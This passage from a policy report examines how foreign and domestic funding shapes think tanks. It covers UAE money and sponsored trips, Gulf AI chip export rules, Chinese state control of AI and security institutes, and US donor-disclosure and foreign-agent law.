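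Otaiba approved the question before paying for the study, and because the study was private, the UAE could have shelved it if it had disliked the answer. The published emails don't show him changing any findings. CNAS's donor list showed that the embassy gave money, but only a leak revealed what the embassy had ordered.

The Project On Government Oversight reviewed lobbying records and found that arms makers, foreign governments and think tanks had all pressed for looser drone guidelines. General Atomics, which makes large military drones, spent at least $270,000 in three months of 2020 on lobbying that covered the guidelines. CNAS's study was therefore one small part of a campaign that extended beyond the UAE. Lobbyists for the UAE later sought a drone sale, but it never went through, according to Freeman.

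Emirati officials have also been able to comment on other think tanks' drafts. Leaked emails show that Otaiba received a draft Atlantic Council report on Iran, The Signal reported. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank with the UAE among its main donors, softened a statement about Saudi Arabia in 2018 after Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi. The draft had called for specific punishments, but the published version recommended only "additional steps to reassess" relations. The Signal did not show that the UAE had asked for the change, and editors often soften statements for other reasons.

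### Study trips

The UAE also flies analysts to the Gulf to meet its leaders. For a trip in spring 2017, its public relations firm estimated that business-class fares would cost $150,000, which the embassy would pay. CNAS and Center for American Progress staff helped organize the trip, and the other guests included experts from conservative think tanks. The plan included a meeting with Mohammed bin Zayed, now the country's president, but none with dissidents or human rights lawyers.

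An embassy official wrote that the aim of the trips was "to educate these influential policy analysts" on Emirati policy, and that many of them had held senior government posts. CNAS called the trips fact-finding missions and said dozens of countries organize similar ones. Both descriptions can be true, since analysts learn a lot from meeting decision makers, and the host chooses which ones they meet.

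Chips are now a main subject of these trips. In October 2024 a group from CSIS, RAND and other think tanks went to the UAE to study its AI plans, and the UAE paid for some of the travel. According to an endnote in CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*, RAND paid for its own staff, CSIS paid for the research and writing from general funds, and the UAE had no say in the text. The embassy suggested some of the meetings, and the group could refuse them.

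The group learned things on the visit that would have been hard to learn in Washington. They toured a data center, and Emirati executives told them of plans to build 10 to 100 times more capacity than the existing agreement with Microsoft covered. The visitors still doubted that G42, the UAE's leading AI company, had really cut its ties to China, because its Chinese investments had reportedly moved to another Abu Dhabi fund overseen by the same official.

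In December 2025 the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank that studies the region, organized another trip, sponsored by the embassy. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Notes from the UAE* (2025) gives one guest's account and discloses the sponsorship in its opening sentence. The guest supported chip export controls on China and was "under no illusions" about why they had been invited. Unlike perspective filtering, which doesn't require changing anyone's mind, inviting skeptics is an attempt to persuade them. If the trips work, they could influence analysts whose employers would never accept an Emirati grant.

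### Gulf demands for chips

The UAE and Saudi Arabia want AI to replace some of their income from oil. The UAE hopes to get 20% of its non-oil economy from AI by 2031. Both countries have money, land and cheap energy for data centers, but they need chips from American companies such as Nvidia.

In 2023 the Biden administration began requiring licenses for sales of advanced chips to both countries because it feared that China might obtain the chips or rent their computing power over the internet. G42, whose chairman is the UAE's national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, promised to drop its Chinese partners. It told the CSIS group that it had scrapped Chinese equipment worth up to $2 billion. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, and late that year Washington reportedly approved exports of Nvidia chips to a Microsoft-run site in the UAE.

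The Gulf states got much larger promises in May 2025. The Trump administration dropped the Diffusion Framework, which would have capped the UAE's purchases, and the president then visited the region. A preliminary agreement would have let the UAE buy about 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. G42 and its partners announced a data center campus that would eventually use 5 gigawatts of power, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. Its first phase, Stargate UAE, would serve OpenAI.

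In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved only 35,000 chips for G42 and the Saudi company Humain. G42 alone had sought 100,000 a year, and Humain had announced plans for 600,000 over three years, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). American officials were still worried about G42's ties to China. The Financial Times had reported in October that, according to American intelligence from 2022, G42 had supplied Huawei with technology that China's military used to improve its air-to-air missiles.

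### The July 2026 rule

On 10 July 2026 the Commerce Department moved the UAE into the group of countries that gets the most favorable export treatment, alongside close American allies. The details are in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). Three kinds of buyers in the UAE can now get advanced chips without a license:

- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies in general.
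- G42 and its cloud computing subsidiary, Core42.
- Eight American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.

Everyone else in the UAE still needs a license or must apply to join the list. The approval for G42 and Core42 ends on 6 April 2027 unless the department acts. If they have not become American companies by then, they must apply to keep it. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42.

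The rule also removed the UAE from the group of countries subject to extra restrictions over missile technology, almost exactly ten years after CNAS invoiced the embassy for its study. Exporters still need authorization to send the UAE large drones, but they can now use more exceptions, such as one for displaying drones at trade shows. Nobody has shown that the study contributed to this change, and other lobbying and diplomacy took place during that decade.

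The department justified the rule mainly by citing military and commercial ties. It praised the UAE's role in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran, and cited more than $1 trillion in Emirati investment in the United States. Freifeld (2026), reporting for Reuters in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, also connected the decision to Iran, noting the UAE's growing importance to American strategy there. The UAE had also reaffirmed a promise to match its purchases with investment in American AI infrastructure, according to Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE* (2026).

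Just Security's contributors thought the United States got little in return, since the UAE had made no visible new concessions on its relations with China. They suggested that personal ties might also have helped. Sheikh Tahnoon had bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency company founded by the families of President Trump and his Middle East envoy, Steve Witkoff. They did not show that the purchase had affected the rule, but it was about 25 times all the UAE funding for think tanks that the tracker has recorded since 2019. If Emirati money influenced the decision, think tank donations were probably not the most important part.

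### The Iran war and the November rule

The war strengthened the UAE's case in Washington but damaged its business plan. Iranian drones and missiles hit data centers in the UAE and Bahrain, and Amazon's servers in both countries had been offline since early March. Just Security's contributors estimated that a data center in the UAE would probably earn less than one in the United States if the war delayed construction by six months, raised building costs other than computing equipment by 10%, and added yearly war insurance of 0.5% of the investment. Before the war, the UAE's main advantage was speed, since connecting a 100-megawatt center took about 22 months there, compared with two years in the United States.

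Washington tightened its rules again on 19 November 2026, a week after Jensen Huang's resignation. Sending advanced chips to any data center that rents large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies now requires a license, according to *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight. The UAE's approved buyers kept their general exemption. But the July rule had left restrictions on particular uses in force, so G42 would apparently need a license if it rented that much computing power to Chinese customers. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security also threatened to downgrade countries that tolerate evasion.

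This answers part of an objection that Just Security's contributors raised in July. Earlier licenses had limited China's remote access to Emirati data centers, and those limits no longer applied to buyers who had stopped needing a license.

### Six think tanks on the chip deals

One might expect think tanks that took Gulf money to favor the deals, and those that refused it to be more critical. Two articles were broadly favorable. In *Sheikh Tahnoon in Washington*, Soliman (2025) wrote for the Middle East Institute that the UAE's turn to technology strengthened America's position against China. In *U.S.-UAE AI Cooperation*, Hussain (2026) wrote for the New Lines Institute that Washington should ease chip restrictions so that the UAE would keep financing American data centers. Hussain also wanted the chips to contain location trackers and yearly sales to depend on Emirati cooperation.

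Others were warier. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), which takes a hard line on China, responded to the news about G42 and Huawei with *New Tech Transfer Between UAE and China* (2025). *The Gulf Is America’s Next AI Security Test* (2026), from the Washington Institute for Near East Policy, called for outside checks on Gulf companies. The table lists these articles and the two accounts of study trips alongside what is known about each think tank's Gulf funding.

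| Think tank | Position on chips for the Gulf | Known Gulf support | Funding policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle East Institute | Soliman, April 2025: favorable | A secret $20 million gift from the UAE, reported in 2017 | Accepts donations, keeps editorial control and publishes exact amounts |
| New Lines Institute | Hussain, January 2026: favorable, with safeguards | None identified | Not established; the article gives the author's own views |
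| CSIS | CSIS, January 2025: support Microsoft's projects, but "proceed with caution" | Over $1 million from the UAE for its headquarters; some travel for this study | Accepts government money and publishes donors in ranges |
| Foundation for American Innovation | Foundation for American Innovation, December 2025: reported that opinion in Washington had "clearly turned" toward cooperation | The December 2025 trip | Not established; the article disclosed the sponsor |
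| FDD | FDD, October 2025: consider suspending technology transfers | Unknown | Names no donors |
| Washington Institute | The Washington Institute, November 2026: verify companies' ties to China independently | None known | Refuses foreign government money, but names no donors |

This section leaves out the Institute for Progress, which also works on chip controls, because the work Feith cited to the Senate was about Chinese chip production, not the Gulf.

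The Middle East Institute fits the expected pattern best. The Intercept (2017) traced its search for Emirati money to 2008, when a consultant acting for its president told Otaiba that he had committed to raising $50 million from the UAE. The Intercept also reported that some of the institute's Emirati money came from arms deals. Foreign arms makers who sell to the UAE must usually invest in its economy, but the government sometimes accepted cash instead and passed it on. The institute's leaders did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment. The institute has since become one of the few think tanks to publish exact donation amounts, and Soliman's article links to its donors.

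Funding and position match least at CSIS. It had taken Emirati money for its building and travel, yet its researchers questioned the UAE's promises and raised the possibility that Emirati AI could one day compete with America's. The two most critical think tanks do not name their donors, so it is unclear whether they take money from donors with a stake in the issue. The Washington Institute's policy bars money from foreign governments but allows it from private donors with strong views about the region.

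Six hand-picked articles can't show that funding influenced what the analysts wrote. Soliman was writing a month before the May 2025 deals, while the Washington Institute's Elizabeth Dent wrote after the Nvidia scandal, when almost everyone in Washington had become more suspicious. FDD's article came from its China program, where a report about Huawei would naturally cause alarm, while Soliman studies technology and business in the Middle East. That difference in focus could explain why FDD and Soliman disagreed, without any influence from donors.

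Researchers could run a better test around the April 2027 deadline. If G42 has not become an American company by then, the U.S. government will have to decide whether to keep exempting it. Researchers could collect everything think tanks publish about that decision, have readers who don't know the donors rate each article for or against G42, and compare the ratings with Gulf gifts from earlier years. The test would still miss articles that analysts decided not to write and think tanks that hide their donors.

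## How China funds and directs its AI and security institutes

American think tanks take money from funders who often want different things, while most Chinese think tanks belong to the Communist Party or the state. The party or state funds them, picks the heads of the official ones, and receives much of their frankest work confidentially. Still, some Chinese experts say publicly that AI could wipe out humanity, and the government has let them represent China abroad.

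### Who controls the institutes

A Chinese directory listed 1,928 active think tanks in 2022, according to *Whispering advice, roaring praises*, a study by MERICS, a Berlin institute that specializes in China. Most are public bodies. "Official" think tanks are units of the party or government, under party secretaries who hold bureaucratic rank. "Semi-official" ones belong to universities and other public organizations, and "civil" ones register as private groups.

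| Institute | Who controls or backs it | Work on AI or security |
|---|---|---|
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Tests AI models, organizes companies' safety pledges |
| China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR) | Ministry of State Security, according to American analysts | Foreign affairs, above all the United States |
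| Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS) | State Council, China's cabinet | Policy research; also rates other think tanks |
| Academy of Military Sciences | The armed forces | Military theory and technology |
| Tsinghua University's policy centers | A public university | AI governance, talks with American think tanks |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | The state | Builds and tests AI models |
| Shanghai Institutes for International Studies | Shanghai's city government | Foreign policy |
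| Concordia AI | Private | AI safety research and meetings |

Chinese media seldom mention who controls the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR). In notes on an essay by Zha Daojiong, CSIS calls it a top think tank under the Ministry of State Security, China's main foreign intelligence agency. The US government's Open Source Center described the same tie in *Profile of MSS-Affiliated PRC Foreign Policy Think Tank CICIR* (2011). Foreign scholars who meet CICIR's researchers may not know that they are talking to part of an intelligence service, and a list of donors would not show this.

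Chinese institutes that take private money are still subject to party control. The Chongyang Institute for Financial Studies, which comments widely on relations with the United States, began in 2013 with a grant from a private investment company. It belongs to Renmin University, whose party committee can veto the institute's activities and start disciplinary proceedings. MERICS thinks the committee probably has little effect on the institute's daily work or choice of topics, but the donor could not overrule a veto.

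Private think tanks also need an official sponsor, either a government department or a social science federation. Under rules from 2017, the sponsor reviews the think tank's political work, staffing, seminars and foreign contacts. A think tank that loses its sponsor can lose its legal registration. In 2019 the authorities forced the closure of the Unirule Institute of Economics, a well-regarded private center that favored market reforms.

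The Center for China and Globalization (CCG), which calls itself China's largest independent think tank, reports that it is funded by donations and grants from Chinese private firms and multinational companies. MERICS suspects that CCG has links to the United Front Work Department, which the Communist Party uses to cultivate allies outside the party. Until 2021, CCG's founder sat on the council of an association that the department guides. CCG responded in a statement that it belongs to neither the government nor the party.

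### The 2015 guidelines

In January 2015 the party and the State Council issued guidelines for "new type" think tanks. Rogier Creemers of Leiden University translated them as *Opinions Concerning Strengthening the Construction of New Types of Think Tanks* (2015), now available from DigiChina. The guidelines define a think tank as a nonprofit organization meant to serve policymaking by the party and government. They make party management of think tanks a basic principle and also task them with explaining policy to the public and presenting China's views abroad.

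The guidelines also call for competing policy recommendations to be discussed on equal terms, and for officials to compare several think tanks' assessments before major decisions. The party reconciles this debate with control through the principle "Persist in doing research without forbidden zones, and propaganda with discipline." Researchers may, in principle, study almost anything, but they face limits on what they tell the public. Think tanks need permission to publish work that party committees or governments commissioned, as well as anything that touches on national security or on scientific or commercial secrets.

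China's leadership planned to build 50 to 100 "national high-end think tanks." It started with 25 in December 2015 and had 29 by 2020, eight of them at universities, according to *From National High-End Think Tanks to High-End Science Popularization Think Tanks* (Wu Xiaohua, 2021). Wu was deputy head of a research academy under the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency. The party's propaganda department leads the program, and the central government funds it through the National Social Science Fund. The Academy of Military Sciences (2021), one of the first 25, describes itself as a brain trust for the party leadership and the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces.

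The program's fairly generous financial rules let think tanks spend the money on salaries and bonuses, set no cap on any category's share, and list only what think tanks may not buy. The funding works somewhat more like general support than a project grant, but the propaganda department oversees the program and a council under the fund's leadership evaluates the results.

### How officials set topics

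Scholars who want state research money have to fit their proposals to official priorities, though some funds are stricter than others. The National Social Science Fund (2026) lists "AI development and governance," technology ethics and the effects of digital technology on jobs among its priority directions for the year, which are broad enough for many kinds of project. The fund does not publish detailed topics for each discipline, and applicants must write their own titles, according to Sun Yat-sen University's *Explanation of Changes to the 2026 National Social Science Fund Annual Projects* (2026). The university warned its staff not to copy a priority direction as a title.

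The fund's political conditions are stricter than its limits on topics. In a notice about the fund, Shanghai University of Finance and Economics asks applicants to keep to the correct political direction and better serve the work of the party and the state. A scholar can therefore study how AI affects factory workers, but would be unwise to propose studying whether the party should regulate AI at all.

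Other funders assign the exact question. The Beijing Social Science Fund (2026) requires applicants in two of its three project groups, those on building a Chinese system of knowledge and on Beijing's modernization, to use the title they are given. Applicants in the third group may explore basic academic questions of their own. The *2026 Open Fund Guide* (2026) of the National Key Laboratory of Big Data and Decision, at the military's National University of Defense Technology, lists 12 topics and sets research goals for them. One topic is the structured knowledge that AI would need to support command decisions.

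Officials can also commission a study directly or invite several think tanks to bid for it. A leader who reads a report can write a request for more research on it, sometimes with funding.

### Internal reports and leaders' comments

Chinese think tanks prize *pishi*, the comments that leaders write on internal reports, whereas American think tanks tend to count media mentions and appearances before Congress. *Dig Deep and Reach Wide* (Zhao 2022) explains how the *pishi* system works, drawing on interviews with six officials, nine scholars and three university administrators.

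1. A scholar writes a short report, normally under 6,000 words, that describes a problem, proposes solutions and names who should act.
2. A local party office, a think tank's own sponsor or the Xinhua news agency passes it up to the party's central General Office.
3. Editors there select reports for internal journals, which circulate among the leaders.
4. A leader who finds a report useful writes a comment on it, and officials are expected to act.

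The comments vary in force. One scholar received a comment with an instruction for a named department to address the problem, and ministries quickly investigated. A second comment was only a request that the relevant departments study the report, and little happened. An interviewee told Zhao that the General Office receives tens of thousands of reports a year and that the top leader comments on a few hundred.

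Researchers have strong reasons to seek comments from party leaders on their reports. Some institutions pay up to 100,000 yuan for a report that earns a comment from a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's top body. That is about as much as the average Chinese academic earned in all of 2018 (90,000 to 120,000 yuan). Universities also count such a comment toward promotion, as roughly equal to a paper in a leading international journal. Since 2014, scholars with a comment from a leader of ministerial rank or above have been able to skip the National Social Science Fund's evaluation, which normally involves peer review.

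Local officials also compete for reports because the General Office ranks them by how many they contribute. The city of Yinchuan set every department a quota of 20 pieces of information a month and awarded 30 points for each one that drew a comment from a central leader. Universities submitted 25,805 reports in 2019, more than three times the 2011 total, and government agencies accepted about 45% of them.

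These rewards do not always encourage flattery. Zhao found that leaders turned to academics partly because local governments hid problems and ministries' own institutes defended their ministries. Leaders tolerate more criticism in secret reports than in public, and an academic whose report displeases a leader risks little beyond never getting that leader's comment. Private groups can also reach leaders. In 2018 President Xi Jinping commented on a report from a private think tank in Shenzhen, and the report helped shape the plan to integrate that city with Hong Kong and its neighbors.

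Still, researchers know who will judge their work. A South China Morning Post columnist argued in *China’s think tanks overflow, but most still think what they’re told* that researchers guess what the leaders want and form their conclusions to match. American analysts admit to similar self-censorship, but Chinese researchers have one very large funder instead of many. The newspaper's *China’s think tanks need to do more* (2025) reported experts' complaints that the country's 2,000 or so policy groups were producing fewer "constructive comments." Zhao's sample, which was small and recruited through personal contacts, cannot show how common such caution is. Outsiders who read only published work will tend to overestimate it, because the frankest reports are secret.

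The state also rates think tanks as institutions. The *AMI Think Tank Application Form* (2025), from an evaluation institute at CASS, opens with a pledge that the applicant has had no major public-opinion or "ideological security" incident since its founding. The form later asks whether the applicant reviews the content of its research and events. Applicants can also report that they struggle to reward staff because they cannot get proof of a leader's comment, which may be secret.

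### Foreign money

The Chinese Communist Party has long suspected foreign funders of having political aims. An internal party notice known as Document Number 9 described Western ideas of civil society as a tool of "anti-China forces." Under China's law on overseas nongovernmental organizations, in force since 2017, foreign foundations and think tanks must either register an office with the police, sponsored by an approved Chinese agency, or work through a Chinese partner that files a notice of each temporary activity. Chinese groups may not carry out activities with money from an overseas organization that has done neither, and overseas organizations may not fund political activities.

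Think tanks in China therefore need official consent to accept foreign money, so a foreign foundation could not fund a new policy center there as freely as Open Philanthropy funded CSET. The CASS form reflects this restriction, as its list of income sources includes central budgets, company commissions, donations and rent but has no separate entry for foreign funding. Foreign funding appears only in the questions about foreign relations, where think tanks state whether they have written rules on accepting it and how they share the costs of joint projects.

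These rules also affect how private AI safety groups can work. Concordia AI, based in Beijing, gains access by cooperating with better-connected organizations. In July 2025, it and Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework for managing the risks of advanced AI, along with tests of Chinese and foreign models. A foreign donor to such work would have to consider whether the money might make those partners more cautious.

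### China's AI safety association

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is the best test of how far the state directs its AI experts. It launched in February 2025 alongside the Paris AI Action Summit, as China's counterpart to the British and American government AI safety institutes. According to AI Safety in China, Concordia AI's newsletter, it has eight founding members: Tsinghua University, Peking University, an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, three state-backed laboratories and two think tanks under the industry ministry.

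The initiative came largely from experts. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, trace it to a small group well connected at home and abroad, including Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize; Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council; and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister. Some of them had been warning about advanced AI for years. After Britain and the United States founded their institutes in 2023, several Chinese groups tried to become the national equivalent, and some set up rival websites. The association brought the main institutions together, so the government did not have to choose one.

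The government's consent mattered, however, and it has kept the association weak. When Singer and colleagues studied the association in mid-2025, it had no staff, research team or budget of its own, whereas Britain's institute started with £50 million a year and more than 100 employees. The association used Tsinghua's address and phone number, and its website was only in English. Its English name puts safety before development, while its Chinese name puts development first. This suggests that Beijing mainly wanted a voice in international talks.

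An official of the planning agency has since confirmed that the government backs it, according to *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, an October 2025 follow-up in AI Frontiers by the same three researchers. They still found no dedicated staff or budget, and concluded that safety came second to growth. Their evidence of influence on policy is suggestive at best. The official summary of an April 2025 Politburo study session on AI warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for monitoring and emergency response systems. The experts may have helped persuade the leaders, or the leaders may have reached that view without them.

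### What Chinese experts argue about in public

Chinese experts can openly discuss the risk that AI could cause human extinction. Yao told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that without action "we are going to be eliminated," and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed an international statement on the risk in May 2023. Both did so before the party leadership called for an AI safety supervision system in July 2024, so they were not repeating a slogan. Others emphasize growth. DeepSeek, the country's best-known AI developer, signed industry safety commitments in December 2024 but was absent when CnAISDA and CAICT renewed them the next summer.

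MERICS suggests that Chinese experts who depart from the official line may be brave, may be useful to the party, or may have been assigned the role by it. Its example is Feng Yujun of Fudan University, who has consistently criticized Russia's invasion of Ukraine while Beijing supported Moscow. Yao's warnings carry less risk because Xi has publicly praised his scientific work and his views help China claim a place in global AI governance. The first two explanations can both be true, since a sincere scientist can also be useful to the government.

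Open models have produced a sharper dispute, though the best-known exchange is with a foreigner, the Canadian scientist Yoshua Bengio, who warns that releasing powerful models for anyone to download could lead to catastrophe. Fu challenged him in a newspaper article about the association's launch, arguing that open models may be easier to misuse but that their transparency helps people find problems. Her position suits China, whose companies lead in open models. But the association's founding document calls for the ability to "curb the proliferation and operation of dangerous models," which would be very hard once a developer had published a model. Xue and Yao have also written with Bengio about extreme risks, so experts in the same network have grounds to disagree over open models.

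Outsiders have much less to read on military AI. Fu's center at Tsinghua has held long-running talks with American think tanks on AI and national security, so Chinese experts do discuss its dangers with foreigners. But the defense university's laboratory is seeking help building command systems, and none of its 12 titles is about whether commanders should rely on them. An American defense laboratory's call for engineering proposals would probably look much the same, but in the United States a critic could find a think tank, foundation or newspaper to publish the opposing view.

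There is little public debate in China about political control of AI. China's rules for generative AI require developers to assess their models, mainly to prevent politically sensitive output. The debates that Singer and colleagues describe concern catastrophe, innovation and open models, not whether the party should decide what chatbots may say about politics. MERICS finds that independent or critical policy research has become nearly impossible in China, although hundreds of smaller think tanks on technical subjects still work fairly freely. Experts can disagree when the leadership is undecided or wants several options, but they mostly keep quiet in public when an answer would limit the party's power.

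### Compared with an American federal center

The federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) that RAND and others run are the American bodies most like China's state institutes, because both serve government clients who can keep the results secret.

| | Chinese state institute | American FFRDC |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Officials assign it or invite bids; some funds let scholars choose within broad themes | The sponsor approves each project; staff may help shape it |
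| Conclusion | Must stay within the party line in public; more latitude in secret reports | Federal rules require objectivity and independence |
| Publication | Commissioned work needs permission | The agency can restrict release |
| Reward | Leaders' comments, cash, promotion | Yearly grades and renewal of the agreement |
| Other outlets | Bodies that the party also manages | Other funders, universities, Congress, the press |

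The Chinese and American funding systems are most alike at the beginning and end of a study. An American sponsor can reject a question or suppress the findings as effectively as a Chinese ministry can, and both reward researchers who please them. A Chinese scholar who chooses an AI topic for the National Social Science Fund may even have more say over the question than a RAND analyst working on an Army contract.

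Chinese institutes and American federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) differ most in how freely they can reach conclusions. An American agency may dislike a center's finding, but the center does not have to show that its work serves a political party. FFRDCs are also only one part of the American system, so if Washington cancelled a center's agreement, its analysts could publish their criticism elsewhere. In China, Unirule's economists lost the institution that had published their criticism.

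In 2026, Hegseth slightly narrowed the gap in independence between American and Chinese think tanks by favoring fellowship hosts that had seldom opposed the Pentagon in public, a test similar to the one Chinese institutes face. But Hegseth could only withdraw the Pentagon's officers from think tanks, not close the think tanks or review their publications.

### American funding in the party's press

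In June 2026 People's Daily Online, the website of the Communist Party's main newspaper, published *From dark money campaigns to official narratives*, which retold an investigation by Taylor Lorenz in *Wired*. Lorenz had found that Build American AI, a nonprofit linked to a political fund with donors from OpenAI, Palantir and the venture capital industry, was paying for social media posts that presented Chinese AI as a threat. Marketing agencies offered influencers $5,000 per TikTok video, and some influencers did not disclose who was paying.

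People's Daily Online went beyond those facts, which are damaging in themselves, and called the campaign an extension of an official American narrative that included an intelligence assessment, congressional hearings and a government test of DeepSeek's models. It offered no evidence that officials and the campaign's donors had worked together. It mentioned think tanks only once, as amplifiers of the message, and gave no names or sums. The article also left out Nvidia's lobbying to sell more chips to China, so its readers saw American money spent on only one side.

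The article ended by calling for "transparent, fact-based discussions." The party's 2015 guidelines called for systems to make think tanks' budgets and funding public. Ten years later, the CASS form listed financial disclosure as one of ten things a think tank's website might contain.

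## What must be disclosed and what is

No American law makes think tanks publish a list of their donors. Most of what the public knows about their funding comes from lists they choose to publish, grants that foundations must report and, occasionally, leaks. Several federal laws reveal some of the funding, but Congress wrote them mainly for other purposes, such as checking that charities deserve their tax exemption or exposing foreign propaganda.

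### Tax returns

Most think tanks are tax-exempt charities and file a Form 990 every year. The form covers income, spending, pay and activities so that the Internal Revenue Service can check that the organization still qualifies for tax exemption, according to the Joint Committee on Taxation's *Description of H.R. 9772, the "Foreign Funding Transparency Act"* (2026). Anyone can look up a think tank's total revenue or its president's salary in its return.

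The donors' names go on Schedule B, an attachment that generally lists people and organizations that gave at least $5,000. The IRS receives the names, but a think tank can remove them from the public copy. The amounts usually stay, so a reader may learn that someone gave $3 million but not who.

This secrecy is meant to protect people who give to unpopular causes. In 2021 the Supreme Court stopped California from demanding Schedule B from every charity that raised money in the state, partly because some donors feared harassment. The same secrecy covers missile makers, which need that protection less than private citizens do.

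CSET is part of Georgetown and files no return of its own, so its finances disappear into the university's.

### Foundation grants and donor-advised funds

Private foundations file a different return, Form 990-PF, which lists each grant with its recipient, amount and purpose. Databases such as Grantable collect these entries, so a reader can look up a think tank and see which foundations funded it. Companies don't have to publish anything similar unless they give through a foundation. This may be one reason journalists have written much more about Open Philanthropy's grants than about Nvidia's.

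Donor-advised funds, the kind of account through which much of Horizon's money passed, obscure where a grant originally came from. The donor takes a tax deduction for money paid into an account at a sponsoring charity and later recommends grants, which the sponsor reports as its own. Grantable's *The Rand Corporation*, for example, lists $48,000 to RAND in 2024 from Vanguard Charitable, one of the largest sponsors, but does not identify the account holder.

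Suppose a chip company's founder puts $5 million into such an account and recommends giving it all to a think tank that opposes export controls. The sponsor's return would show a grant to the think tank, and the think tank's public return would show a $5 million gift without naming the donor. The founder's name would appear only on the sponsor's Schedule B, which the public can't see either. Even if the founder's private foundation had put up the money, its return would show a grant to the sponsor, with nothing connecting that grant to the think tank.

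### The foreign agents law

The Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) comes closest to revealing what a donor asked for. According to Mondaq's *FARA's Future* (2026), it covers people who act "at the order, request, or under the direction or control" of a foreign government, party, company or person to influence American policy or opinion. They must register with the Justice Department and report their political activities, including which offices they contacted. If CNAS had registered for the drone study that the UAE ordered, the public might have learned of the order from a filing rather than from hackers.

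Think tanks usually rely on FARA's exemption for those who engage "only" in genuine religious, academic, scientific or artistic pursuits. Inside Political Law's *DOJ Releases FARA Advisory Opinions That Scrutinize Nonprofit Activity* (2022) explains that the exemption ends when an agent engages in political activities for the foreign principal. This limit is awkward for security think tanks because much of their work is trying to influence policy.

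The Justice Department has sometimes told nonprofits whether they must register as foreign agents. In 2022 it advised an unnamed organization to register because it planned to approach defense policymakers for foreign clients, arrange meetings with officials, and write a study to "foster bilateral exchange and cooperation" with a foreign government. Responsible Statecraft's *Can think tanks be foreign agents?* (2022) pointed out that many think tanks regularly do such work. A lawyer quoted in the article couldn't tell whether the department objected to the study or to the meetings that might follow. Such opinions apply only to the organization that asked.

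In October 2024 the department also advised an American nonprofit to register over a conference abroad. The nonprofit planned to run it with a foreign organization and pay for American policymakers and journalists to attend, according to Mayer Brown's *FARA Enforcement in 2025* (2026). The Emirati study trips were similar, except that the embassy paid the fares itself. But in June 2025 the department decided that an American group that built on a foreign organization's work did not have to register if its advocacy served its own American mission and no foreign government directed it. Most think tanks would say they meet both conditions.

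### FARA enforcement in late 2026

In February 2025 Pam Bondi, then attorney general, told prosecutors to bring criminal FARA charges only for conduct resembling traditional espionage. She also disbanded the FBI task force whose investigations had led to many FARA cases. Prosecutors still pursued most of their existing cases. One defendant is Sue Terry, a former CIA analyst who later worked at think tanks. Her 2024 indictment accuses her of publishing articles and giving interviews at the direction of a South Korean intelligence officer. She asked the court to dismiss it, arguing that prosecutors had unfairly singled her out for work on behalf of a close ally. The law firm Mayer Brown expected the court to hear her motion in January 2026.

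Prosecutors have since won at least one large FARA case. In May 2026 a jury convicted the former congressman David Rivera of secretly lobbying for Venezuela. On 16 September the Justice Department issued a press release reminding the public of FARA's penalties. In its alert on the release, *DOJ Reminds Public of Penalties for Unregistered Foreign Agents* (2026), the law firm Wiley called criminal enforcement "relatively quiet since last year".

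The department is also rewriting its FARA regulations. In August it announced that it was considering a final rule but gave no date, according to Mondaq's *Final Rules (Finally)?* (2026). The changes it described would widen the exemptions that companies and law firms use, but it didn't mention the academic exemption. On 23 November, *Companies Can Prepare For Likely Changes To FARA Regime* (Bowman and Ginsburg, 2026) still described changes as likely.

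A think tank that openly takes a foreign grant and decides for itself what to write therefore has little reason to fear a criminal charge, but it may have more reason to fear a politically motivated investigation. In September 2025 President Trump told the FBI-led terrorism task forces to pursue FARA charges against nonprofits that support "domestic terrorism," and Mayer Brown advised think tanks with foreign ties to take note. The Quincy Institute wants much more disclosure but also thinks the law is vague enough to be misused. It cites members of Congress who accused the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, of being an agent of China but produced no evidence that China directed it.

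### Bills in Congress

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *Think Tank Transparency Act* (2023) on 30 March 2023. According to ExecutiveGov, it would have made think tanks tell the Justice Department about foreign government money within 90 days of receiving it. The bill never left the Judiciary Committee and lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. Representative Lance Gooden introduced a similar House bill, the *Think Tank and Nonprofit Foreign Influence Disclosure Act* (2025), which would make public certain gifts from foreign governments and parties. A year later, its committee had not acted on it.

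The Foreign Funding Transparency Act has advanced further. The House Ways and Means Committee approved it 23 to 18 on party lines, according to PwC's *Tax exempt org transparency and foreign influence bills advanced*, and formally reported it to the House on 27 August 2026. PwC advised clients to prepare for more oversight even if the bill is unlikely to become law this year.

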